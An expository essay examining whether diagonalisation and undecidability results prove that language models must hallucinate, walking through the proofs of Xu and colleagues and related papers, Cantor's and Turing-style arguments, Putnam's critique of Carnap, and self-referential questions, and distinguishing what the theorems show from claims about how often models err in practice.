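# Do undecidability and diagonalisation show that language models must fail on some kinds of question?

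## What is being claimed about language models?

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are computer programs that take in text and produce more text a word or part of a word at a time. Some of what they produce is fluent but false, which researchers and journalists call hallucination. In most research on hallucination, people run experiments to measure how often models err and to find ways to lower the rate. Since 2024, several papers have instead used computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve at all. They conclude that no engineering will ever remove hallucination completely, because some errors follow just from a model being a computer program.

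Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make a strong version of the claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They write in the abstract that, for any family of models that a program can list, a proof method called diagonalisation "guarantees inputs on which some model must fail". In the theorem behind this result, which is stronger, every model in the family fails. They also write that undecidable questions, such as whether a given program will ever stop running, "induce infinite failure sets for all computable predictors". They describe such questions, including whether a loop in a user's code will terminate or whether a set of axioms contains a contradiction, as "questions users naturally pose to LLMs".

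A year earlier, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) had made a similar argument in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*. They concluded that new architectures, better data and fact-checking could not eliminate hallucination. They drew on undecidable problems and on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which no reasonable list of axioms yields exactly the truths of arithmetic.

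### Models as functions

A mathematical function assigns outputs to inputs, and it is computable if some program calculates it. A program may run forever on some inputs and never give an output. A function is called total computable if some program computes it and gives an output after finitely many steps on every input. In the 1930s mathematicians defined "computable" in several ways that looked very different, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* recounts that the definitions all turned out to be equivalent. A limit proved in this field therefore holds for every kind of computer and every design of model.

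Mohsin and colleagues largely follow the definitions in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which treats a trained model as a total computable function from strings of text to strings of text and ignores its internal workings. This seems a fair idealisation, because a deployed model does a bounded amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces and stops at a length limit, so it always finishes. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, which a plain function cannot capture, but randomness offers no obvious way to avoid hallucination. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) models the language model as an idealised computer that can toss coins, and also concludes that hallucination is inevitable.

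The other half of the set-up is the ground truth function, usually written f, which assigns the correct answer to every question. Xu and colleagues give as examples "Fish" for the question whether a shark is a fish or a mammal, and "101" for the sum of the binary numbers 10 and 11. They assume exactly one correct answer per question, though one can also let f assign a set of acceptable answers. A hallucination is then simply a disagreement. If the model h, given the question s, outputs h(s), and h(s) ≠ f(s), the output is a hallucination. (Strictly, Xu and colleagues apply the word to the model: it hallucinates with respect to f if at every stage of its training there is at least one question it gets wrong.)

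This sense of "hallucination" is wider than the everyday one because it includes errors regardless of their cause, such as a slip in long multiplication or a wrong answer at the end of an otherwise careful chain of reasoning. It is also narrower because it excludes invented details in a short story, where there is no correct answer to contradict.

A computably enumerable family is a set of models that one program can list, one after another, so that each member eventually appears. A program can list all possible programs by writing each as a string of symbols and going through the strings in order. But no program can list exactly those that produce an output on every input. The restriction to computably enumerable families matters little for existing models. Xu and colleagues point out that all current models run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some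 fixed power of the input's length, and that a program can list a family containing every such model.

### Cantor's diagonal

In 1891 Georg Cantor published an argument that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Suppose someone claims to have a complete list, and its first five sequences begin as follows.

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
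| Sequence 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Sequence 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| New sequence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row flips each digit on the diagonal (which reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 1). It therefore differs from sequence 1 at place 1, from sequence 2 at place 2, and, if continued in the same way, from every sequence n at place n, so it is missing from the list. Adding it to the list doesn't help, because the same construction applied to the longer list produces another missing sequence.

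Building an object in this way is called diagonalisation. The procedure itself is computable. If a program can print the list, a program can also print the bottom row. To find the nth digit, it works out the nth sequence as far as place n and flips the digit there. Cantor's construction carries over to language models when the rows stand for models, the columns for yes-or-no questions, and the bottom row for a ground truth function.

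### The halting problem

The halting problem is the class of questions about whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Many of these questions are easy and some are extremely hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For over three centuries nobody could tell whether such a program would stop, until Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does.

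Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof that no program can correctly report, for every program and every input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose there were such a program, H. Then one could write another program, q, which takes any program p and runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "yes", q enters an endless loop, and if H outputs "no", q stops at once. Now suppose q is run on its own text. If H reports that q halts, q loops for ever, and if H reports that q does not halt, q stops. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct, so H cannot exist.

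Here q is a program that predicts its own behaviour and then does the opposite. The argument is the same as Cantor's, except that the table lists programs down the side and the same programs as inputs along the top, and its entries are "halts" or "does not halt" instead of digits.

An undecidable problem is an infinite class of yes-or-no questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. A single question is never undecidable, because its answer is either "yes" or "no", so either a program that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" gets it right. A finite collection of questions is never undecidable either, because a program can store the answers in a table. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program stops on a given input. If the program does stop, running it for long enough will show this, but no general method can recognise every program that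 runs for ever.

Mohsin and colleagues, like many textbook authors, credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor the proof just given in that paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and proved that related questions are undecidable, such as whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and the phrase "halting problem" appears in Martin Davis's 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since a method for solving the printing problem would also solve the halting problem, and vice versa.

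Halting is one of many undecidable properties of programs. By Rice's theorem, every property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text is written, is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that language models must hallucinate can mean at least three things.

(a) For each model there is some possible truth on which it fails.

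(b) There is one fixed, meaningful class of questions on which every model fails somewhere.

(c) Models fail often on the questions people ask.

For a single model, (a) is almost trivial to prove. If f gives the opposite of the model's answer to every yes-or-no question, then the model is wrong about everything, according to f. Diagonalisation is harder because it constructs a single f that every model in a listable family fails to match, but f still depends on the family. Nothing in the construction makes f the truth about any subject that people care about. To apply the theorem to actual chatbots, Xu and colleagues add the premise that their formal world is part of the real world, and their conclusion depends heavily on that premise.

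Claim (b) reverses the order of choice. We fix the subject first, without reference to any model, and no model then answers every question about it correctly. In symbols, (a) is the claim that for every h there is an f such that h(s) ≠ f(s) for some question s, while (b) is the claim that there is an f such that for every h, h(s) ≠ f(s) for some s. If "every model" covers all total computable functions, the f in (b) cannot be computable, because a program computing f would then be a model that never errs. So (b) needs an undecidable problem, whereas a computable ground truth is enough for (a). Halting is the standard example of an undecidable problem. Any model that must reply "yes" or "no" to every question about halting gets infinitely many of them wrong. The questions it gets wrong may vary from model to model, and the proof does not establish whether anybody would ever ask them.

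Claim (c) is about how often models err, rather than whether they err at all. A model can err on infinitely many inputs and still err rarely. Suppose all possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a model errs only on those whose number is a perfect square. It makes infinitely many errors, but only 1,000 in the first million questions (0.1%) and a million in the first trillion (0.0001%). So it does not follow that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", as Mohsin and colleagues comment after arguing that each model errs on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki makes a similar point in *Hallucinations are statistically negligible*, arguing that the computability results concern an infinite set of inputs in the worst case, and that such a set may have very little probability. Frequent errors also need not come from undecidability. A model could err often because it is bad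 at naming capital cities, though nothing about capital cities is undecidable.

The proofs concern (a) and (b), while the practical dispute is about (c). The remark that users naturally pose undecidable questions is meant to connect the two, but the examples support it less than they seem to. Someone who asks "Will this loop terminate?" has one loop in mind, and the undecidability of the whole class does not imply that a model will answer wrongly about that loop. Mohsin and colleagues also list the request "Generate a sentence you cannot generate". This is a different kind of case, because any sentence a model produces is one it can generate, so no correct response exists.

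### How the claim reached the public

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* brought the proof by Xu and colleagues to general readers in 2024, within months of its release. The three researchers told the magazine that every model has some part of reality it cannot learn, and that it will inevitably hallucinate there. Their statement combines claim (a) with the further premise. The article opens with a different kind of error. A federal judge had fined a New York law firm $5,000 after a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief that contained more than six invented court cases. Undecidability has no bearing on this error, because one can check whether a case exists by searching a finite set of records. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a related objection in the same article. He thought the proof appeared accurate but was too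 broad to explain much about why specific fabrications happen, and he noted that models also hallucinate on simple requests.

Later coverage has been less careful about which argument supports which conclusion. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs, that models cannot carry out or verify tasks "beyond a certain complexity". After Wired featured the paper, Landymore reported it for Futurism under the headline *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, which omits that qualification, though the article includes it.

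A library guide at Illinois Tech tells students that "we now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable", though they can become less frequent. Its references include a September 2025 Computerworld headline saying that OpenAI had admitted hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, and the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang. The paper's argument is statistical and does not rely on diagonalisation or the halting problem.

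## How does the diagonal proof against a whole family of models work?

A ground truth function that reverses a finished model's answers is enough to make that one model wrong. Xu and colleagues want a single function that a program can compute and that every model in an infinite family fails to match at every stage of its training. Their Theorems 1 and 2 prove that such a function exists for any computably enumerable family. Theorem 3 extends the conclusion to every computable model, but the function is then chosen separately for each model.

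### Listing every stage of training

A model changes as it learns, so Xu and colleagues treat it as a series of states. They number all possible questions s₀, s₁, s₂ and the models in the family h₀, h₁, h₂, and so on. State j of a model is the function it computes after training on the correct answers to the first j questions. There is no last state, so the family's states form a grid that is infinite in both directions, with models down the side and amounts of training along the top.

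Diagonalisation needs a single list, and a list that went along the first row of the grid would never get to the second. Xu and colleagues use the Cantor pairing function, which works through the grid one diagonal at a time and puts state j of model i at position

k = (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j.

The untrained h₀ is at position 0, the untrained h₁ at 1, h₀ after one example at 2, the untrained h₂ at 3, h₁ after one example at 4, and h₀ after two examples at 5. Every state of every model appears exactly once. We write gₖ for the state at position k.

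The truth depends on what the states answer, and the states depend on their training examples, which come from the truth. Xu and colleagues do not discuss this apparent circularity, but their numbering resolves it. In the formula, j is never larger than k, so gₖ has seen at most the answers to s₀ up to sₖ₋₁. If one fixes the answers in order, all the examples that gₖ needs are ready when one reaches sₖ.

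### From one error to almost nothing but errors

The proof of Theorem 1 defines the correct answer to sₖ as any string other than gₖ's output on sₖ. Strings can be numbered, so the string right after gₖ's output will do. A program can compute this answer by finding the state gₖ, running it on sₖ and taking the next string. Every gₖ is therefore wrong about sₖ, so every state of every model in the family hallucinates.

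Xu and colleagues acknowledge that one wrong answer per state might be negligible, so Theorem 2 shows that every state gives infinitely many. In its proof, the correct answer to sₖ must differ from the answer given by each of the states g₀, g₁, …, gₖ. That rules out at most k + 1 strings, and infinitely many remain. So g₀ is wrong about every question, g₁ about every question from s₁ onwards, and gₖ about every question from sₖ onwards. The proof therefore shows something stronger than the theorem states, which is that each state is right about at most finitely many questions.

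As a small example, suppose the answers are whole numbers and the family consists of three models that have stopped learning. Model 0 always answers 0. Model 1 answers with the number of the question. Model 2 doubles that number and adds 1.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 3 | **5** | 7 |
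| Truth by Theorem 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Truth by Theorem 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first truth adds 1 to each number in bold. There is no fourth model to contradict on Question 3, so the true answer there can be any number, and the table uses 3. Model 2 is then right about Question 0 and Model 1 is right about Question 3, which is possible because the construction guarantees errors only on the diagonal.

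The second truth is the smallest number that none of the models included so far has given. On Question 2 the models answer 0, 2 and 5, so the truth is 1. Model 2 gets Question 0 right because it only enters the construction at Question 2, but from Question 2 onwards all three models are wrong on every question.

After Question 3, the second truth stays at 1 forever. A program that answers 2 on Question 1 and 1 on every other question therefore never makes a mistake, but it isn't one of the three models. Adding it to the family as Model 3 would change the truth to 2 from Question 3 onwards, and a different program would then be infallible.

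### Yes-or-no questions and a faulty retelling

The construction in Theorem 2 needs an unlimited number of possible answers. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are allowed, and that the family contains one model that always answers "yes" and another that always answers "no". One of them is right on every question, so no choice of correct answers can make both wrong about the same question, let alone about all but finitely many. The same problem arises with any finite set of answers, because the family can include, for each answer, a model that always gives it.

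This matters because undecidable problems consist of yes-or-no questions. Each model can still err on infinitely many questions, but different models err on different ones. For example, if the correct answers alternate between "yes" and "no", a model that always answers "yes" and a model that always answers "no" each err on every second question.

Mohsin and colleagues give a version of both proofs meant to work with two answers. In their Theorem 1, the truth on sᵢ is the second answer if hᵢ gives the first, and the first answer otherwise. This diagonal argument is sound, but the text around it contains mistakes. They note that the set of all computable models is countable and infer that it has a computable enumeration, which does not follow and is false. They also call the existence of a truth outside the family a premise of the argument, but it is the conclusion.

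Their Theorem 2 has a more serious error. To make every model wrong infinitely often, they set the true answer to sₖ to the opposite of the answer given by model number k mod (k + 1). But dividing k by k + 1 always leaves remainder k, so the construction only ensures that hₖ is wrong on sₖ, as the plain diagonal does. Suppose h₀ always answers "yes" and all later models always answer "no". The true answer is then "no" to s₀ and "yes" to every other question, so h₀ is wrong only on s₀.

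The theorem is still true, and the proof is easy to repair by contradicting the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, where each run starts from 0 and goes one model further than the last. Every number comes up infinitely often, so every model errs infinitely often. Each model's guaranteed errors become sparse, however. The first 100 runs take up 5,050 questions, and only 100 of these (about 2%) have an answer chosen to contradict h₀.

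### Why no program can list all the models

Theorems 1 and 2 are about computably enumerable families, and the family of all total computable functions is not one of them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the standard proof, which is itself a diagonal argument. Suppose that some program lists all the total computable functions on the whole numbers as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Define a new function g by the rule

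g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1.

A program can compute g(x) by going down the list to fₓ, running it on x and adding 1. This always gives an output, because every function on the list always gives one. So g is a total computable function and must be on the list, say at position i. But then g(i) would have to equal fᵢ(i), and by definition it equals fᵢ(i) + 1, so the list cannot exist.

The argument fails if the list can include programs that run for ever, because fₓ(x) may then have no value to add 1 to. So it does not rule out a list of all programs.

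Theorem 3 treats one model at a time because there is no list of all models. Xu and colleagues pick an arbitrary computable model h and apply Theorems 1 and 2 to the family containing only h. They note in a footnote that the truth differs from one h to the next. So when they conclude that all computable models hallucinate, they mean that each model has some computable truth, built for that model, which it fails to match at every stage of training.

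Existing chatbots all belong to one listable family, so Theorem 2 gives a single ground-truth function that makes each of them wrong on all but finitely many inputs.

### Which comes first, the model or the truth?

In Theorem 1, the family of models is fixed first and the correct answers are defined afterwards. For every computably enumerable family H, there is a computable function f such that, for every h in H, h(s) ≠ f(s) for some question s. Since f is computable, some program outside the family answers every question correctly. If H contains every function that is computable in polynomial time, a program for f must take longer than polynomial time, but it is still an ordinary program that always stops. The theorem rules out a computably enumerable family that has a faultless model for every possible subject, but it does not seem to identify a subject that is beyond all machines.

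*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem in which the truth is fixed before the model is chosen. Under this single truth, every computable model answers infinitely many questions wrongly (Theorem 8). The proof uses the same cumulative construction, but on a list of all computable models. Such a list exists because programs are strings and strings can be put in order, although no program can print it. The correct answer to the i-th question is the first string that none of the first i models outputs for it. Since every computable model gets some answers wrong, the truth cannot be computable.

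| Result | What comes first | What comes second | Is the truth computable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Theorems 1 and 2 | A listable family of models | One truth for the whole family | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 3 | A single model | A truth for that model | Yes |
| Suzuki and colleagues, Theorem 8 | One truth | Any computable model | No |

Suzuki and colleagues describe their theorem as a straightforward but technically stronger modification of Xu and colleagues' theorems. It has the same order of quantifiers as claim (b), that every model fails somewhere on one fixed, meaningful class of questions. But it is not clear that the questions mean anything, because the only thing that makes an answer correct is that the first few models on an arbitrary list do not give it. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that enough good training data can still make hallucinations rare.

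### Learning from examples

The states in these theorems are stages of training, so Theorem 3 shows that no single training procedure can learn every computable truth from examples. Theorem 4 of Xu and colleagues gives a more concrete case involving linear orders, which arrange things in a line, such as words in alphabetical order or songs in a ranking.

The proof builds an order two items at a time. Before any training, the model is asked whether item 1 comes before item 0. If it answers "yes", the proof puts 0 before 1, and if it answers "no", the proof puts 1 before 0. The model is then trained on the result and asked whether item 3 comes before item 2. The proof places both new items after the old ones, again in whichever order makes the model wrong, and repeats this for each later pair. At every stage, the model has been trained on all the comparisons between earlier items and is still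 wrong about the new pair. The order is computable because extending it only requires training the model a little further and running it once.

The argument depends less on computers than it seems to. The comparisons between old items fit either order of the new pair, so the model can only guess. A person would do no better against an opponent who heard each guess before fixing the order. The proof assumes that the model is computable only so that the resulting order is computable too. Alphabetical order, by contrast, does not depend on anybody's guesses, and a short program gets it right for every pair of words.

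In a related theorem, the model has to guess the shape of the whole order. The order either has a first item and goes on for ever in one direction, like 0, 1, 2 and so on, or goes on for ever in both directions, like the positive and negative whole numbers together. Whenever the model guesses "one direction", one of the next two items goes below everything so far and the other goes on top. Whenever it guesses "both directions", both go on top. If the model guesses "one direction" infinitely often, the order keeps growing downwards and all those guesses are wrong. If it guesses "one direction" only finitely often, the order eventually stops growing downwards, and the model's infinitely many guesses of "both directions" are wrong.

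Xu and colleagues adapt several of their results from E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper on language learning. In Gold's set-up, a learner receives examples one at a time and guesses a rule after each. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses are correct and no longer change, although it need not know when it has reached that point. Shafer's *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021) describes this as a popular formal model of learning until the 1980s.

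Gold's approach also leads to positive results. If a program can list all the candidate truths, the learner can always choose the first one on the list that fits every example so far. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the right one, and each eventually conflicts with an example. Once all of them have been ruled out, the learner settles on the truth for good.

Xu and colleagues state a theorem of this kind in an appendix. For any computably enumerable family of total computable truths, some model can learn each of them perfectly from finitely many examples. A single model could therefore learn every truth that is computable in polynomial time, though it might need an impractically large number of examples. They also prove a converse, that the truths a given model can learn always fit inside a computably enumerable family of this kind.

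The two appendix theorems also help to explain why the learner fails in Theorem 3. It fails because no program can list all the computable truths. Suzuki and colleagues think the core of the diagonal arguments is that there are uncountably many possible truths. That cannot explain the theorems of Xu and colleagues, who consider only computable truths, because there are only countably many of those.

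### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same kind of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly any given evidence supports any given hypothesis. Putnam proposed two conditions for such a method. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the method's probability for the correct next observation should eventually rise above one half and stay there. Second, the method should be computable. Putnam proved that no method of Carnap's kind can meet both conditions.

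Sterkenburg gives a shorter, simpler version of the original proof. Take any computable method that estimates the probability that the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s will be a 1. Whenever the estimate is above one half, make the next symbol a 0, and otherwise make it a 1. A program can produce this sequence, but the method never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half.

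Laplace proposed a simple rule for predicting the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. After n symbols, of which m were 1s, it puts the probability of another 1 at (m + 1)/(n + 2). The first estimate is 1/2, so the construction starts the sequence with a 1. The next estimate is 2/3, so a 0 follows. The estimate then returns to 1/2, so the next symbol is a 1. The result is the repeating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., a simple pattern that Laplace's rule never detects. A better method would detect the alternation, but the construction would then produce a more complicated sequence to defeat it. Theorem 3 uses much the same argument, with questions instead of positions in a sequence.

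Putnam thought that this was a special weakness of Carnap's approach, because another method seemed to meet both conditions. In that method, scientists propose hypotheses, and at each point one accepts the first in line that fits the data so far. More than fifty years later, Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argued that the comparison is unfair. If the hypotheses come from outside, the method may be relying on help that no program could provide, since no program can list all the computable hypotheses. Carnap's methods would do just as well with the same help. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the whole method is computable and the diagonal argument applies to it. So the proof is correct, but it applies to every computable method of prediction, not only Carnap's.

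Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a method that does learn every computable pattern. They widened the class of methods much as one widens the class of total computable functions to include programs that may never stop. Their method is not computable, so a program can only approximate its predictions and cannot determine how close the approximation is. Anyone who uses the method has to stop approximating at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if a program determines when to stop, the result is another computable method, which fails to learn some computable patterns. Sterkenburg concludes that any learning method one can run must rest on assumptions that suit only some circumstances.

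Putnam also wanted the language of an inductive logic to be rich enough for science. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that this requirement conflicts with computability. If the language includes arithmetic and every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1, then no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no program can compute them. If the probabilities are tied to what is provable instead of what is true, a formula can define them, but they are still not computable. Here the facts of arithmetic are fixed from the start, not chosen in response to the learner.

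Carnap doubted that the patterns in Putnam's first condition were worth learning. One of Putnam's examples was a series of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap wanted to consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the ones just before it, and replied that "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law". Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, and that an adequate inductive logic would have to do the same.

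## Can the diagonal question be one that people would ask?

In a diagonal proof, the correct answer to a question can change with the model, which doesn't happen with ordinary factual questions. If a developer retrains a model and its answer to "What is the capital of France?" changes from "Paris" to "Lyon", the correct answer is still Paris. The proof's questions s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are just strings of text, and one of them could be that same question. But the proof makes the correct answer differ from some model's output, so if that model outputs "Paris", the correct answer in the proof is something other than Paris.

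A natural query class is a class of questions that people have some reason to ask and that one can define without reference to the model being tested. Questions about capital cities form such a class, and so do sums. The questions in a diagonal proof do not form one, even if each is in ordinary English, because nobody can work out the correct answers without first running the models.

In Wang and colleagues' version of the theorem, a model gives each possible output a probability, and a question can have many correct answers. For the i-th question, they count only the i-th model's most probable output as wrong. If the question is about the capital of France and that output is "Paris", then every other output is correct, including "Lyon" and "seven". The theorem guarantees only that each model gives the wrong answer to its own question a probability of at least one divided by the number of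 possible outputs. For outputs of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰. A real model usually gives its most probable output a much higher probability, but this does not follow from the theorem.

### Could the real truth match by coincidence?

A defender of the theorems might reply that the true answers to real questions could happen to match the answers constructed by diagonalisation. Xu and colleagues' premise that their formal world is part of the real world seems to depend on something like this.

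The function in their Theorem 2 cannot match the true answers if those include arithmetic. Under that function, each model in the family answers at most finitely many questions correctly. But the family of all polynomial-time models includes one that always outputs "4", and that model is in fact right about infinitely many questions, such as 5 − 1, 6 − 2 and 7 − 3.

Theorem 1 only requires each model to be wrong once, which is harder to rule out. But the method that children learn at school gives a polynomial-time program that adds any two numbers correctly. This program belongs to the family, so the correct answers to addition questions cannot make every member wrong. The same is true of capital cities, where a program only needs a table of answers.

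A coincidence is therefore possible only for subjects that no model in the family gets entirely right. Some subjects are like this because their answers take too long to compute, and others, such as the halting problem, because no program can compute their answers. But showing that a given subject, such as medicine or law, is this hard takes a separate proof.

### Questions about the model's own answer

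Sometimes the correct answer depends on what the model outputs. Suppose someone asks a model "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" and allows only "yes" or "no". If the model answers "yes", it has not answered "no", so its answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the correct answer was "yes", so it is wrong again.

The question still has a correct answer, which is "yes" if the model outputs "no" and "no" if it outputs "yes". A bystander can give this answer, and if the model does not choose its words at random, the bystander can find it in advance by running a copy of the model. The model's failure does not show ignorance, because a program that always prints "no" would be wrong even with a perfect description of its own behaviour in memory. If the rules allowed whole sentences, the model could avoid the problem by printing "My reply is longer than one word", from which the correct answer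 follows.

Rabern and Rabern (2008) use this kind of question in *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*. The puzzle is to work out which of three gods always tells the truth, which always lies and which answers at random. Rabern and Rabern ask a god whether it is about to reply with its own word for "no". The liar can give either reply, because both are false, and the random god tosses a coin. The truthful god understands the question as well as the other two do, but it cannot give either reply without saying something false, so its head explodes.

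People have the same limitation. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that the human mind is not a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a reply by Whiteley, who proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but anyone else can assert it without contradiction. It would be odd to conclude from this that everyone else knows something Lucas doesn't.

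A post on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, discusses a similar-looking question that has no correct answer: "Is the answer to this question 'no'?" If the correct answer is "yes", then it is "no", and vice versa. The question is about the correct answer itself, not what a particular speaker will say, so it makes no difference who replies. A ground truth function has to leave it out or give it an empty set of acceptable answers.

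When questions are about a model's own output, the answers that the diagonal proof assigns can actually be the correct ones. Let question k be "Will model k answer 'no' to question k?", and suppose that every model answers either "yes" or "no". The correct answer is then always the opposite of what model k outputs, just as in the diagonal proof with two answers. So the reply about coincidence is right about one subject, the models' own answers. But each model is certain to fail only on the question about itself. Another model can answer that question correctly by running the first one, if it has enough time. Since the questions mention the models being tested, they are still not a natural query class.

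### A sentence that the model cannot generate

Wang and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate, similar to the request from Mohsin and colleagues. They count silence or refusal as failing the task.

The example does not quite fit the theorem, because the request excludes every output the model could give. In the theorem, only the model's most probable output is wrong, so the model would have been right if a different output had been most probable.

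Whether there is a sentence that a model cannot generate depends on the model. Suppose that a model gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability but has to stop after 100,000 words. With enough luck, it could produce any sentence within that limit, but it could not produce "It was a very, very, very long day" with a million "very"s, although another program could print it. If the model had no length limit, it could produce any sentence. The model does not lack information in either case. It can describe the sentence with a million "very"s and correctly explain why it cannot comply with the request. A person asked to say a sentence that they cannot say is in the same position.

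Mohsin and colleagues call their examples, including this one, "not contrived". People may well type the request into a chatbot as a joke or a test, but they have little reason to want the sentence it asks for. The example is therefore weak evidence that undecidability matters in ordinary use.

Wang and colleagues use the same device in a theorem to argue that retrieval can act as an oracle. They define the true answer to a question about the model's own output as "The answer is not" followed by whatever the model outputs.

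### Forecasts that change the outcome

Self-reference also occurs in more practical settings, such as when a user asks an AI agent what it will do next. This is usually harmless, because the agent can say that it will open a file and then open it. A yes-or-no forecast has no correct answer only if the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast. If the outcome is the same whatever the forecast is, there is one correct forecast, and if the outcome always matches the forecast, both "yes" and "no" are correct.

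In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully and doesn't have one. The agent never announced the forecast, but the driver could make it false because the driver had worked out what it was and was willing and able to act on it. A forecast can also make itself true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, a forecaster warns that a midnight tsunami will kill people along the shore. The warning draws sightseers, and some of them drown.

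A numerical forecast can often be correct even when announcing it changes the outcome. Suppose a traffic service forecasts that a share x of drivers will use a certain bridge. The announcement puts some drivers off, so the share who actually use it is 0.9 − 0.8x. A forecast of 40% would be wrong, because 58% of drivers would then use the bridge, but a forecast of 50% would be exactly right. A forecast that matches the outcome it produces is called a fixed point. There is at least one whenever the true share varies continuously with the forecast.

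### Predicting someone who wants to be unpredictable

Scriven went on to argue that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if the predictor keeps the forecast secret. He distinguished this from the need for secrecy: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He considered a person who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong, and who has the same information about themselves as the predictor and enough time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that the person would choose a particular option, the person would find this out and choose another. So the information implies either a false prediction or none.

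The philosophers Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in this argument. Scriven assumed that the predictor and the person being predicted (the "avoider") both have time to finish their calculations. The predictor must work out what the avoider will do, including the avoider's own calculations, and the avoider must repeat the predictor's calculations. Suppose that predicting someone always takes at least one step more than that person's own calculation. Then each needs more steps than the other, which is impossible, so they can't both finish. If the predictor finishes and the avoider doesn't, the prediction can be correct. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has failed only for lack of computing time.

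Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an avoider whom that predictor cannot predict, but they reject the stronger conclusion that there could be one avoider whom no predictor can predict. This is the difference between claims (a) and (b), with predictors in place of models. They also consider an avoider who can take as long as necessary. They argue that if the predictor can do so too, neither ever finishes unless the hidden premise is true.

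The objection does not affect the diagonal proofs. A total computable model always finishes, so a program that computes the diagonal truth can wait for the model's output and then return a different one.

People can defy a prediction much more easily if they can see it. A user can ask a chatbot which hand they are about to raise, read the answer and raise the other hand. The chatbot's mistake doesn't reveal a gap in its knowledge of people, since it might correctly tell a third person that the user will do the opposite of whatever it says. Reversing the prediction before giving it wouldn't help either because, as Lewis and Richardson note, someone trying to defy a prediction contradicts whichever one comes last.

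Scriven thought that statistical predictions were just as easy to falsify. If the prediction is that someone will choose from one half of the options r% of the time, the person can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But this fails when r is 50, because 100 − 50 is also 50. To falsify the prediction for every value of r, the person would need a rule with a sudden jump, such as always choosing from that half if r is below 50 and never otherwise.

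### Restoring consistency with random answers

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they may be unable to compute. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a number p between 0 and 1. The oracle answers 1 if M outputs 1 with a probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer at random, with any odds. An answer of 1 therefore means that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 means that it is at most p. Both answers are true when the probability is exactly p.

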